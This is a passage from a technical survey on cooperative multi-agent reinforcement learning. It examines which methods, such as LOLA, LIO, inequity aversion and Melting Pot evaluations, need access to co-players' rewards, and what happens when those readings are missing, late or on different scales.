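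MADDPG agents are therefore well-informed selfish learners. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a MADDPG critic would learn that the agent earns 3, 0, 4 or 1 depending on both players' choices, and the agent's policy would then move towards defection. The critic estimates how the co-players affect the agent's return, but not how the agent affects theirs. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) notes that MADDPG uses separate critics to handle differing reward functions, and that a team with one reward needs only a single shared critic. It adds that few researchers still use MADDPG, although many algorithms have adopted its centralised critic. The label "centralised training" shows only that these algorithms pool information somewhere, so one has to check the critic's target to see whose reward it contains.

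### Choosing an equilibrium

Some older methods do keep an estimate of every player's return. They extend Q-learning, in which, as Du and colleagues describe it, an agent keeps an estimated return for each action in each state. After a step, it moves the estimate for the action it took towards

r + γ × (highest estimate in the next state)

With several players, the value of an action in the next state also depends on what the others do there, so the agent must predict their choices.

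*Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Hu and Wellman, 2003) replaces the highest estimate with the agent's value at a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. Finding an equilibrium requires the value of each combination of actions to every player, so the agent keeps a value table for each player and updates it with that player's reward. *Correlated Q-Learning* (Greenwald and Hall, 2003) instead uses correlated equilibria, in which a shared random signal recommends an action to each player and no player gains by ignoring its recommendation. There may be many such equilibria, and the utilitarian version of the algorithm picks one with the highest total value across all players.

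In the Stag Hunt, where hunting together and foraging together are both equilibria, the utilitarian rule selects hunting because its total payoff is 4 instead of 2. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the rule has no effect because mutual defection is the only equilibrium. The algorithm uses the same rewards as a program that trains agents on the sum of payoffs, but only to select among outcomes that selfish players would accept.

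Each learner here reads every co-player's reward after every step. Without these rewards, it can't update its Q-tables for the other players or work out which combinations are equilibria. It could use ordinary Q-learning and treat the others as part of the environment, but it would then have no way to choose the better equilibrium.

### Predicting how a co-player will learn

An agent can also use a co-player's reward to influence what the co-player learns. The LOLA method, from *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, assumes that the co-player will adjust its policy to increase its own return. A LOLA agent estimates how its own behaviour affects that adjustment and changes its own policy to steer the co-player's learning.

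Let V₁ and V₂ be the two agents' expected returns, and let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of their policies. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ in proportion to ∂V₁/∂θ₁, the effect of its parameters on its own return. A LOLA agent changes θ₁ in proportion to

∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η × (∂V₁/∂θ₂) × (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)

where η is the size of the learning step it assumes the co-player will take. (With many parameters, these derivatives are vectors and matrices.) The last factor describes how agent 1's behaviour changes the direction in which agent 2 learns, and it contains V₂, the co-player's return.

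The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is simple enough to work through by hand. With the payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1 used earlier, each player gets 1, plus 3 if the other cooperates, minus 1 if it cooperates itself. Suppose agent 2 cooperates in each round with probability q, regardless of what happened before. Agent 1 cooperates with probability k if agent 2 cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise defects. Leaving aside discounting and the first round, the average payoffs are

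V₁ = 1 + (3 − k)q

V₂ = 1 + (3k − 1)q

Let k be 0.2, q be 0.5 and η be 0.1. One LOLA update of k then goes as follows.

1. Agent 1 calculates the direct effect of raising k on its own payoff. This is −q, or −0.5, because it would give up some gains from defecting. An ordinary learner would stop here and lower k.
2. It calculates how much it gains if agent 2 cooperates more. This is 3 − k, or 2.8, and again depends only on its own payoff.
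3. It predicts agent 2's next learning step, which is η(3k − 1), or −0.04. Agent 2 is about to cooperate less. **This step needs agent 2's reward.**
4. It calculates how raising k would change that learning step. The answer is 3η, or 0.3. **The 3 is what agent 2 gains when agent 1 cooperates, so this also needs agent 2's reward.**
5. It multiplies 2.8 by 0.3 and adds the direct effect, which gives 0.84 − 0.5 = 0.34. The result is positive, so agent 1 raises k.

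Once k exceeds one third, 3k − 1 becomes positive and agent 2's own learning starts to favour cooperation, because agent 1 now returns cooperation often enough to make it the more rewarding choice for agent 2. If agent 1 could not observe agent 2's reward and used 0 instead, the correction in step 5 would disappear and agent 1 would lower k, as any selfish learner would.

In larger games, agents can't calculate these derivatives exactly, so they estimate them from recorded episodes. To estimate the last factor, the LOLA agent multiplies each reward that the co-player received by terms describing how both agents' earlier actions depended on their policies. It therefore needs the co-player's reward at every step of these episodes for each update.

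In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma of the LOLA experiments, mutual cooperation gives each agent −1 per round and mutual defection −2. Pairs of LOLA agents with exact derivatives averaged −1.06 and learned tit-for-tat (cooperating first, then copying the partner's last move) in 81% of cases. Pairs of ordinary learners averaged −1.98. In a separate test with one agent of each kind, the LOLA agent got −1.28 and the ordinary learner −1.54. The LOLA agent uses its partner's reward to increase its own. The partner also does better than it would against another ordinary learner, but it gains less than the LOLA agent.

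LOLA's first version also needs the co-player's policy parameters. The LOLA paper notes that an adversary would usually hide these, and tests a version that estimates them from the co-player's actions. In Coins, agents with access to the true parameters picked up their own colour about 80% of the time, and agents that estimated them did so about 60% of the time. Ordinary learners took coins of either colour. An adversary would presumably hide its rewards too, but the version with estimated parameters still uses the co-player's rewards in its update. An agent in Coins could perhaps reconstruct those rewards, since it sees the whole grid and both colours of coin, but only if it knew what each coin was worth to its co-player.

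Later papers question other parts of LOLA. *COLA* (2022) points out that a LOLA agent assumes its co-player is an ordinary learner, which is wrong when two LOLA agents meet. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) reports that LOLA agents cooperate when they look only a few of the co-player's learning steps ahead, but try to extort each other when they look many steps ahead. *LOQA* (2024) lists several modified versions of LOLA that are more stable or more consistent. These criticisms concern how the agent predicts the co-player's learning, not where it would get the co-player's reward outside a simulator.

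#### Paying a co-player to cooperate

In Yang and colleagues' method, learning to incentivize others (LIO), agents influence co-players by giving them rewards. Each agent has a policy and a separate incentive function, a network that takes the agent's observation and the others' actions and outputs how much reward to give each co-player. The agents first play an episode, and each recipient updates its policy using its own reward plus the rewards it received from co-players. They then play a second episode with the updated policies, and the giver adjusts its incentive function to increase its own return in that episode minus a penalty for giving rewards.

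The co-player's reward has a smaller role here than in LOLA. In Yang and colleagues' exact analysis of the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns a player 1 more, and a partner's cooperation is worth 2. The recipient's probability of cooperating changes in proportion to

payment for cooperating − payment for defecting − 1

The 1 comes from the recipient's own reward. The giver's update raises the payment for cooperating and lowers the payment for defecting at a rate proportional to 2, the giver's own gain from the recipient's cooperation. The 1 determines how far the payments must move before the recipient starts to cooperate, but it doesn't appear in the giver's update, so the giver doesn't need to know it to move the payments in the right direction.

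This simplification doesn't carry over to neural networks, where the effect of a payment depends on the recipient's policy after its update. In the main version of LIO, the giver can access the recipient's real parameters. The decentralised version estimates the recipient's old policy from its actions, then simulates the update using the recipient's observations and individual rewards. Leaving out those rewards would distort the simulation. For example, if the payment in the Prisoner's Dilemma is 0.5 for cooperating and zero for defecting, the real recipient still moves towards defection, but a recipient simulated without its own reward would move towards cooperation.

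The decentralised version solved the Escape Room with two and three agents, though it learned more slowly. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two LIO agents learned to cooperate and had a joint reward near −2 per round. When Yang and colleagues paired a LIO agent with an ordinary learner, the LIO agent defected and rewarded the other for cooperating, and their joint reward was near −3. Like a LOLA agent, the LIO agent uses information about its co-player's interests to serve its own.

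### Testing whether a co-player is cooperating

Tit-for-tat is easy to follow in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in a grid game no single action counts as defecting. Lerer and Peysakhovich developed approximate Markov tit-for-tat to handle this. They train a cooperative policy and a defecting policy for both players. After training, the agent starts with its cooperative policy and estimates how much its partner gains by departing from the partner's cooperative policy. If the gains add up to more than a set amount, the agent defects for a while and then returns to cooperation. It can estimate the gains with a value function learned in training or by simulating how the game would continue.

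The length of the punishment depends on the partner's payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a partner that defects against a cooperator gets 4 instead of 3, a gain of 1. A round of mutual defection then gives it 1 instead of 3, a loss of 2. One round of punishment is therefore enough to cancel the gain, unless the partner discounts the next round heavily.

During play, the agent observes the partner's actions but not its realised rewards, and it uses estimates based on rewards that the training program supplied earlier. These estimates are useful only if the real partner values outcomes as the simulated one did. If an apple were worth 2 to the real partner but 1 to the simulated one, the agent would underestimate the partner's gain from taking it and might punish too little. Without access to the partner's rewards in training, the agent would need another test, such as whether its own payoff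 is as high as cooperation should make it. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* objects that the designer builds reciprocity into the agent by hand, which makes the method less general than one in which agents learn to reciprocate.

Agents using Foolproof Cooperative Learning (Jacq and colleagues, 2020) also test whether others cooperate. According to *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026), these agents can communicate fully and access one another's actions and rewards. Together they obtain a value function for joint cooperation, which they use to measure cooperation. Morri and colleagues say that the method mostly prevents a standard learner from exploiting its agents, but produces cooperation only when several agents in the game use it.

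### Tuning the agents from outside

A designer can also read everyone's rewards without passing them to the agents. In an outer loop, the designer trains agents with different versions of a social term, measures how they perform, and slightly changes the versions that worked for the next round. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) used such an evolutionary process in *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior*. Morri and colleagues describe this work as learning motivations that encourage altruism and alter the reward each agent learns from. Yang and colleagues contrast this slow evolution, which depends on other agents' performance, with LIO, where the incentives change as fast as the policies.

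With an outer loop, the designer needs only a score for the group at the end of a training run, while a LOLA agent needs its co-player's reward at every step of an episode. If the designer could score each agent only by its own return, selection would probably favour motivations that help an agent exploit its co-players. However, the motivation an outer loop produces may itself take co-players' rewards as input, and the training program would then have to read them at every step as well.

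Designers often run a simpler outer loop by choosing settings by hand. Hughes and colleagues tried a range of values for α and β and chose the pair with the strongest results. They also list the mix of agents in a group as a setting to choose. Choosing settings by comparing collective returns uses all the agents' rewards, even if each agent learns only from its own.

In the table, "reader" means whoever needs the co-players' rewards as numbers.

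| Point of entry | Method | Reader and time | What fails without the rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward | Reward sharing, inequity aversion, SVO | Training program, at every step | The social term; the agent learns selfishly |
| Policy input | Inequity aversion as Yang and colleagues built it | The agent's network, whenever it acts | The network lacks some of its inputs |
| Value network | QMIX | Central trainer, at every update, as one team reward | The team estimate has no target |
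| Critic | MADDPG | No reader | Nothing |
| Choice of equilibrium | Nash Q-learning, utilitarian correlated-Q | Each learner, after every step | The agent can't tell which outcomes are equilibria |
| Prediction of learning | LOLA | Each learner, at every update | The correction; the agent learns selfishly |
| Prediction of learning | LIO, decentralised version | The giver, when it simulates a recipient's update | The giver misjudges how payments change the recipient |
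| Test during play | Approximate Markov tit-for-tat | Training program, before play | The agent can't estimate what its partner gains by defecting |
| Test during play | Foolproof Cooperative Learning | Each agent | The agents lose their shared measure of cooperation |
| Outer loop | Evolved intrinsic rewards | Designer, between rounds of training | Selection can't take account of how others fare |

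## Does a trained agent still need the rewards once it is deployed?

An agent usually doesn't need its co-players' rewards after training if they were used only to compute its training signal. The policy's parameters are then fixed, and the policy only maps observations to actions. If those observations never included a co-player's reward, losing access to the rewards can't change the policy's actions.

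Suppose an agent in Cleanup learned from the average reward of its group. In training, its reward rose whenever a co-player ate an apple, so it learned to clean when it saw dirty water. After deployment, it will still clean when it sees dirty water, even though it is no longer told how many apples the others eat. Demir and colleagues' objection that agents often lose access to others' rewards after training therefore doesn't apply to every prosocial agent.

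The argument that a trained agent no longer needs the rewards assumes that its policy takes no rewards as input and that it has stopped learning. Even then, the argument shows only that the agent will keep behaving as it did in training. Whether that behaviour still has good results depends on whether the environment is the same and the co-players resemble those the agent trained with.

### A selfish co-player

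In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that maximises the sum of the payoffs cooperates even if it knows its partner will defect, because 0 + 4 is more than 1 + 1. After a hundred rounds, the defector has 400 and the agent has 0, but the agent would have had 100 if it had also defected.

Access to the partner's rewards during play wouldn't prevent this. In every round, the partner's 4 plus the agent's own 0 would still be a higher total than the agent could get by defecting. The agent is exploitable because it learned to maximise the combined reward, and it would be just as exploitable in the simulator.

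Giving the partner's payoff less weight doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the agent maximises (1 − c)R_i + cR_j, where c is the weight on its partner's payoff. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting 4(1 − c). Against a defector, cooperating is worth 4c and defecting 1. In both cases, cooperating is better only if c is above 0.25. The agent therefore always defects below that value and always cooperates above it, so no value of c makes it cooperate only with cooperators.

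The same is true of the agents that Madhushani and colleagues trained, which gave their own reward a weight of cos θ and their co-player's a weight of sin θ. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a lone defector gets 5 instead of 4. The four payoffs imply that cooperating is better against a cooperator if θ is above about 34°, and against a defector if θ is above about 14°. Their agents had angles of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°, so the first two should always defect and the last two always cooperate, which fits the unconditional strategies they learned.

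Inequity aversion can produce a more selective agent. With two players, cooperating with a defector leaves the agent's reward 4 below its partner's and is worth −4α, while defecting is worth 1. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 4 − 4β. If β is above 0.25, the agent prefers to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. Hughes and colleagues used a β of only 0.05, but their reward traces make each penalty last for many steps. A frozen policy could carry out this strategy without reading any rewards if the agent can see how its partner behaves and met both kinds of partner in training. Lerer and Peysakhovich's tit-for-tat agent also responds to a defector during play without reading the defector's rewards.

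According to Du and colleagues, an agent that deals with strangers must be able to cooperate reciprocally with like-minded partners while resisting attempts to exploit it. They consider it a core challenge to expose agents to sufficiently diverse behaviour in training, because a frozen policy can't learn a new response after deployment.

### Unfamiliar groups

With more than two players, the results also depend on how many of the others are strangers. Leibo and colleagues, who created the Melting Pot test suite in 2021, give the example of a self-driving car company that doesn't know in advance whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or the majority. The proportion may also change from day to day.

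Melting Pot tests for both possibilities. Developers train a group of agents in a game, and the test then mixes them with background players they did not encounter in training. The trained agents are the majority in some scenarios and the minority in others. The score is the average return of the trained agents only.

In training, developers have unlimited use of the game and may give agents their co-players' rewards and observations. *Melting Pot 2.0* describes the training policy as "anything goes", as long as nobody trains on the test scenarios. In the tests, agents can't learn or see their co-players' rewards and observations. They have a memory, though, so a frozen policy can still react to what its co-players did earlier in the episode.

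Leibo and colleagues trained selfish and prosocial versions of agents using three learning algorithms, A3C, V-MPO and OPRE. Each selfish agent learned from its own reward, while the prosocial agents shared their rewards and each learned from the group's average. All the policies acted on images of the area around the agent. Each agent trained for a billion steps.

The table gives average returns across the three algorithms, calculated from the scores that Leibo and colleagues report. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, eight players walk around collecting "cooperate" and "defect" tokens. When one player fires a beam at another, both get payoffs that depend on the tokens they hold. The Stag Hunt works the same way, with "hare" as the safe choice. In the sixteen-player partnership version of Harvest, two players are needed to defend a room of apples.

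| Game | Agents under test | Background players | Selfish | Prosocial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 8 | None (training group) | 7.2 | 20.5 |
| | 6 | 2 cooperators | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| | 6 | 2 defectors | 7.2 | 6.4 |
| | 1 | 7 cooperators | 26.8 | 5.7 |
| | 1 | 7 that cooperate until a partner has defected on them twice | 44.1 | 8.8 |
| Stag Hunt | 8 | None (training group) | 28.7 | 31.0 |
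| | 1 | 7 that mostly play stag | 32.7 | 18.5 |
| | 1 | 7 that mostly play hare | 25.3 | 4.2 |
| Harvest (partnership) | 16 | None (training group) | 19.9 | 35.0 |
| | 14 | 2 aggressive players | 23.9 | 35.8 |
| | 12 | 4 good partners | 20.8 | 18.4 |
| | 4 | 12 good partners | 23.3 | 3.0 |
| | 4 | 12 aggressive players | 81.8 | 40.1 |

The prosocial agents did better than the selfish ones in all three training groups. When they were in the majority, they sometimes kept this advantage. In Harvest, fourteen of them did as well alongside two aggressive strangers as they had in training. As visitors, they did worse than selfish agents in every scenario in the table.

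Exploitation by other agents explains only part of the prosocial agents' poor showing. Two defectors reduced their return in the Prisoner's Dilemma from 20.5 to 6.4, but selfish agents earned only slightly more with the same partners. The gap was much larger among cooperative strangers. A selfish visitor to seven cooperators earned 26.8 by exploiting them, and the score excludes the cooperators' losses. Much of the prosocial agents' poor showing in these scenarios therefore comes from not exploiting others, which may well be what a designer wants.

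However, this doesn't explain why the prosocial visitor earned only 5.7 among the cooperators, compared with 20.5 in its training group, or the return of 3.0 among good partners in Harvest, because the strangers in both cases were not there to exploit it. The prosocial agents may have relied on their training partners' habits. An agent that learns from the group's average reward gains as much when two other players interact as when it interacts itself, so it may leave others to start the interactions. A visitor with this habit would earn little, since only its own interactions count towards its score.

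Leibo and colleagues give a different explanation for two of the games, the Stag Hunt and Bach or Stravinsky (in which players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes). They say the prosocial A3C and OPRE agents learned only cooperative strategies in training, so defectors could exploit them. This explanation fits the result of 4.2 among the hare players, since playing stag against hare earns little or nothing. It doesn't explain why prosocial agents also did worse than selfish ones among the stag players. Each version of each algorithm had only one training run per game, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

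#### Cleanup

The best evidence that prosocial training can keep its benefits without reward access comes from Cleanup. In the training groups, selfish agents earned 0 with all three algorithms, while prosocial agents earned 37 with A3C, 73 with OPRE and 189 with V-MPO. Leibo and colleagues also trained selfish "exploiters" directly in the test scenarios to estimate the highest possible score. The prosocial V-MPO agents had never met the background players in these scenarios, and they could neither learn nor read any rewards during the test. They still earned 251 in one scenario, where the exploiter earned 160, and 28 in another, where the exploiter earned 0.

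Prosocial training wasn't always better in Cleanup. In three of the test scenarios, the selfish OPRE agents earned more than the prosocial ones, for example 331 against 291. Selfish agents earned nothing by themselves, so some of the background players in those scenarios must have done the cleaning, and an agent that doesn't clean can do very well when others do.

Leibo and colleagues also ran a test without strangers, in which every player was a copy of the same trained agent. The prosocial V-MPO agents' return in Cleanup fell from 189 to 13.5. Some of them had probably specialised in cleaning during training and others in eating, and a group of only cleaners or only eaters would do badly. "Similar co-players" therefore has to mean a similar mixture of roles as well as similar individuals. McKee and colleagues tested random groups from the same population, which checks whether agents depend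 on a particular mixture of roles but not whether they depend on the population itself.

#### Later results

*Melting Pot 2.0* repeated the comparison in 2022 with more than 50 games, over 250 test scenarios and three training runs per game. Prosocial agents again did worse than selfish ones overall, and again only they learned to do significantly better than random play in Cleanup. But this time they were also the best agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt, and the open and partnership versions of Harvest. The new edition changed both the algorithms and the scenarios, so it is hard to tell which change produced the better results. These results suggest that training on a shared reward does not inevitably produce the low scores visitors got in the 2021 table. *Melting Pot 2.0* concludes that an agent that does well across the suite would have to balance self-interest and prosociality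 according to the circumstances.

The scores in the 2022 edition can be misleading because they are on a scale from the worst agent to the best. In Coins, an agent that moves at random loses so many points that every other agent appears to do well, but when the researchers watched the agents play, they found that none had learned to cooperate.

Leibo and colleagues measured the returns of the unfamiliar background players only in scenarios where the trained agents weren't in the majority. These returns were higher on average when the trained agents were prosocial, except in the cooking and chemistry games, where prosocial agents hadn't learned their part of the work. Equality among the background players usually didn't suffer, though it fell slightly in Chicken, probably because not every background player found a prosocial partner to take advantage of.

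A later contest, hosted by AIcrowd, used four Melting Pot games: Cleanup, the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game about planting berries and one about claiming territory. *Beyond the high score* (2025), an analysis of the submissions, reports that the contest again used the submitted agents' average return, scaled so that 0 is the worst of the *Melting Pot 2.0* baselines and 1 is the best. A score above 1 means the agents earned more than any baseline, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma they could have done so by exploiting cooperative strangers. A contest ranking can't show whether the effect of prosocial training lasts once agents lose access to others' rewards, unless one also knows how the agents were rewarded in training and how their co-players fared.

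*Molten Pot*, a 2026 benchmark for agents that learn from recorded games, separates the effects of familiar and unfamiliar partners more carefully. It has one setting with a fixed set of background players, a second in which a single policy must handle all the different groups in a game's recordings, and a third in which the test groups don't appear in the training data. Comparing an agent's results across these settings could show whether it fails because it must handle several kinds of partner or because it meets a new kind.

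### A different environment, or rewards as inputs

Melting Pot changes the co-players but keeps the game the same, so its results provide little evidence about what happens when the environment changes. A frozen policy retains behaviour that improved its co-players' rewards in the training environment, but it has no separate measure of how they are doing. If apples in a new version of Cleanup grew equally well in dirty water, the agent would probably keep cleaning even though this no longer helped anyone. An observer who could read the co-players' rewards would notice that cleaning had stopped making a difference, but the policy could not use that information even if someone supplied it.

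The same problem arises if a new co-player wants different things from the co-players in training. Suppose an agent learned to leave red berries for a co-player that gets a reward of 2 for a red berry and 1 for a green one. If its next co-player prefers green, the agent will leave the wrong berries. The agent would need to recognise the new preference from the co-player's behaviour, and it can learn to do this only if its training partners had varied preferences.

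Some policies need rewards to act. Yang and colleagues' inequity-averse agents, for example, take all players' smoothed rewards as inputs. If the program fills these inputs with zeros after deployment, they look the same as at the start of a game, when nobody has earned anything, however unequal the rewards have become. An agent that learned to fine players with high smoothed rewards would then have no basis for fining anyone. Leibo and colleagues warn that policies that rely on this kind of information will generalise poorly in Melting Pot's tests.

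A designer can avoid the problem by using the extra information only during training. *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (Gemp, Anthony and colleagues, 2022) describes methods for agents that infer other agents' policies and respond to them. These methods use privileged information only in hindsight, to help the network form useful internal representations during training. OPRE, one of the algorithms in Melting Pot, works this way. Its critic sees the co-players' observations during training, while its policy learns to act without them. In principle, a designer could use co-players' rewards similarly, by training a network to predict them from what the agent sees. The trained agent would then act on its predictions, which could be wrong, but it wouldn't need the actual rewards.

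### Continued learning

A frozen policy does not change when the social term is removed. But if the agent keeps learning after deployment from its own reward alone, the learning algorithm will change the agent's behaviour to increase that reward, even if this undoes what the agent learned before.

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how this happens. Suppose a single parameter sets the log-odds of cooperating, and let p be the resulting probability. An ordinary policy-gradient update changes p, on average, in proportion to

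p²(1 − p)² × (value of cooperating − value of defecting)

The difference in brackets is 2 when the agent learns from the sum of the payoffs, whatever the partner does, and −1 when it learns only from its own payoff. At every value of p, the agent therefore unlearns cooperation half as fast as it learned it. If 10,000 updates raised its probability of cooperating from 0.5 to 0.99, about 20,000 more without the partner's payoff would bring it back to 0.5, and it would then keep falling.

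The decline starts slowly because an agent that cooperates 99% of the time rarely defects, so it has few chances to learn that defecting earns it more reward. With the formula above, the probability of cooperating falls more than 600 times faster at 0.5 than at 0.99. An agent could therefore appear reliably cooperative for a long time after losing the social term, then change fairly suddenly. In a larger game, the speed also depends on how much the agent explores and how easily it can find a way to defect that increases its reward.

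If all the agents in a group keep learning in this way, they will eventually earn 1 each instead of 3. If only one does, it will exploit the rest as long as their policies stay frozen. A developer who updates only some agents after deployment could therefore create exploiters by accident.

In some games, however, agents can keep cooperating when they learn only from their own rewards. In the Stag Hunt described earlier, prosocial training makes it easier for two agents to start hunting together. Once both hunt reliably, each has a selfish reason to continue, so neither needs the other's reward anymore.

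The same can be true in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma if the partner reciprocates. In the earlier example, cooperation earns more reward than defection if the partner answers cooperation with cooperation more than a third of the time, and otherwise defects. An agent that learned from its own reward in a group of frozen reciprocators could therefore be pushed towards cooperation. Whether continued learning is safe depends on whether cooperation also earns a selfish agent more reward than defection with the co-players it has after deployment.

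Where continued learning in deployment isn't worthwhile, a developer can turn it off and still improve the agents by collecting examples of new situations and adding them to the simulator. The training program can then read every agent's rewards in the simulator and produce a new frozen policy. This only works if the simulator also represents the new co-players' rewards correctly.

### Language-model agents

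The frozen-policy argument usually applies to agents built on large language models. The model's weights normally stay fixed after training, and it receives no reward during use, so there is no social term to calculate. A model trained on the summed payoff of a game can keep the resulting behavior without access to anyone's payoff, as a small network can.

The choice of training reward affects language models in the same way. In a single Prisoner's Dilemma, a model that maximised the sum of the payoffs would cooperate with a defector, while one that maximised its own payoff would defect. Training with partners that reciprocate could make cooperation worthwhile for either model. Evaluators therefore need to know whose payoffs a model learned from, which partners it trained with, and how often it cooperates.

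A language model with fixed weights can still change its behaviour in response to its context, including a record of earlier rounds. It is therefore easy to give the model its co-players' payoffs in deployment by writing them into the prompt, but the payoffs are then part of the policy's input. A model that learned to divide resources fairly by reading a list of everyone's scores might do much worse without the list. If the other agents report their own scores, the model also has to account for the possibility that the reports are false.

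Tests of language-model agents can also change more of the situation than Melting Pot does. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes a contest at the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. Participants tried out their agents in public scenarios and received feedback, and the organisers then tested the agents in scenarios they had held back. Melting Pot's agents already know the game and only have to deal with new co-players, while agents in this contest also had to work out through their interactions what cooperating meant in an unfamiliar situation. An agent that had learned which actions helped others in the public scenarios would still have to find out what the people or agents in the new one wanted.

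## What happens when reward readings are missing, late or on different scales?

Inequity aversion and social value orientation (SVO) need a reward reading for every co-player at every step. If a reading is missing, the training program has to substitute another value. A reading may also arrive too late to be useful, or be in different units from the agent's own reward.

### Missing readings

The earlier example has five agents with traces of 10, 8, 6, 0 and 0, with α = 5, β = 0.05 and an SVO target of 45°. Suppose each agent can read only its own trace and the program enters zero for the other four.

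| Trace | Inequity term, all readings | Inequity term, unread traces at 0 | SVO angle, all readings | SVO angle, unread traces at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.325 | −0.5 | 19.3° | 0° |
| 8 | −2.725 | −0.4 | 26.6° | 0° |
| 6 | −7.65 | −0.3 | 36.9° | 0° |
| 0 | −30 | 0 | 90° | undefined |
| 0 | −30 | 0 | 90° | undefined |

The penalty of 30 on the two poorest agents disappears, because the program now treats them as level with everyone else. The penalty on the richest agent grows, because the program treats it as 10 ahead of all four co-players. Inequity aversion is reduced to a small penalty on each agent's own recent rewards. An agent can't reduce this penalty by cleaning, since its co-players' gains no longer enter the calculation.

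The agents also lose their reason to punish. When an agent at 0 has all the readings, fining the leader raises its total for the step by about 7.3. If its co-players' readings are all zeros, fining lowers its total by 6. Firing takes 1 from its reward and lowers its trace to −1, and being 1 behind each of its four co-players takes away another 5.

Under SVO, every agent with a positive trace has an angle of 0° however much it earns, so its penalty is constant and gives it no learning signal. For an agent whose trace is 0, the formula divides zero by zero. In many programming languages, the standard two-argument arctangent function returns 0 here, which puts the agent 45° from the target. The gap happens to be the same when the agent has all the readings, so a designer who looked only at this agent's penalty would not notice the problem.

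The program could instead keep the last value it read. If γλ is 0.9, the trace of an agent that eats an apple at every step settles at 10, and a stored reading of 10 stays correct while the agent keeps eating at this pace. If the agent stops, its true trace falls to about 3.5 after ten steps, but the stored value is still 10. If all three richer agents have traces of 10 and stop at once, the correct penalty on an agent at 0 falls from 30 to about 10.5 after ten steps, but the program still subtracts 30.

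A stored value could also fade by 10% a step, as a real trace does when its owner earns nothing. This is correct only if the co-player has stopped eating. Keeping the value unchanged instead gives a limited error while the reading is recent. If agents earn between 0 and 1 per step, an unchanged reading can be off by at most 4.1 after five steps, on a scale from 0 to 10, and by at most 8.8 after twenty.

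Leaving unread co-players out of the average is riskier. An agent at 0 would get a penalty of 50 if it could read only the leader, and no penalty if it could read only the other agent at 0.

Keeping the last value preserves the penalty for being behind, but it doesn't immediately restore the incentive to punish. An agent at 0 that fines the leader still loses 6 at first, because it uses the stored trace of 10 even though the leader's real trace has dropped to −40. The agent sees the benefit only when the next reading arrives, and by then it may be doing something else.

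### Late penalties

Hughes and colleagues tested how much timing matters by delaying the social term, so that agents received each penalty some time after the behaviour that caused it. In Cleanup, they delayed the penalty for being ahead and measured the collective return. In Harvest, they delayed the penalty for being behind and measured how many apples the group ate, a count that excludes the large losses from fines.

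The delay removed the benefit of inequity aversion in Cleanup. In Harvest, agents policed one another effectively only if the penalty for having less reward than others coincided with a co-player's overeating. Hughes and colleagues conclude that inequity aversion helps with credit assignment, the problem of linking an action to its later consequences. They call the prompt penalty an "early warning system".

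The update rule of A3C, their learning algorithm, shows why a delay can matter. A3C judges an action at step t by

u_t + γu_{t+1} + … + γ^{k−1}u_{t+k−1} + γ^k V(s_{t+k}) − V(s_t)

where u is the reward including the social term, V is the critic's prediction and k is the number of steps the algorithm looks ahead. If a penalty arrives within those k steps, it counts directly against the action. If it arrives later, it affects the action only through the critic, which has to predict the penalty from what the agent sees at step t + k. Suppose an agent eats too many apples and then walks to the river. Its view of the river doesn't show what it ate, so the critic has little basis for a prediction. The penalty may even arrive while the agent is cleaning and make it less likely to clean.

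The test is good evidence that timing matters in these two games. But delaying the whole social term differs slightly from delaying only the readings of co-players' rewards, because it also delays the agent's own part of the comparison. If only the readings are late, the agent's own trace is up to date, so an agent that is ahead still gets a slightly larger penalty as soon as it eats another apple, and only the changes in its co-players' traces come late.

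Late readings would therefore probably harm guilt less than the delay test suggests, although an agent that cleans would still have to wait to see its lead shrink. They should do more harm to policing in Harvest, where an agent has to react to a co-player that is overeating now and can detect this only from the co-player's trace.

### Different scales

Even complete readings that arrive on time can mislead if one agent's rewards are larger than another's for reasons unrelated to its behavior. Demir and colleagues define this asymmetry using four payoffs for each agent: R if all cooperate, T if it defects while the others cooperate, S if it cooperates while the others defect, and P if all defect. In a sequential game, these are the agent's expected returns from a given state when the agents follow cooperating or defecting policies. The game is an asymmetric social dilemma if the usual conditions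 for a social dilemma hold for every agent and at least one of the four payoffs differs between two agents in some state.

Taken literally, this definition includes almost any game on a map, since an agent beside an apple has a higher expected reward than an agent far from it. The experiments use a narrower kind of asymmetry, in which two types of agent differ throughout the game, either in their reward functions or in the effects of their actions.

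The simplest example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which payoffs are years in prison, written as negative numbers. The second prisoner has a previous conviction, which adds five years to any sentence they receive. Normalising rescales each prisoner's payoffs so that their worst outcome is 0 and their best is 1.

| First prisoner | Second prisoner | Payoffs | Normalised payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | −1, −6 | 0.67, 0.67 |
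| Cooperates | Defects | −3, −5 | 0, 1 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 0, −8 | 1, 0 |
| Defects | Defects | −2, −7 | 0.33, 0.33 |

In the second row, the second prisoner exploits the first but still gets the longer sentence. Anyone who compared the raw numbers would conclude that the first prisoner did better.

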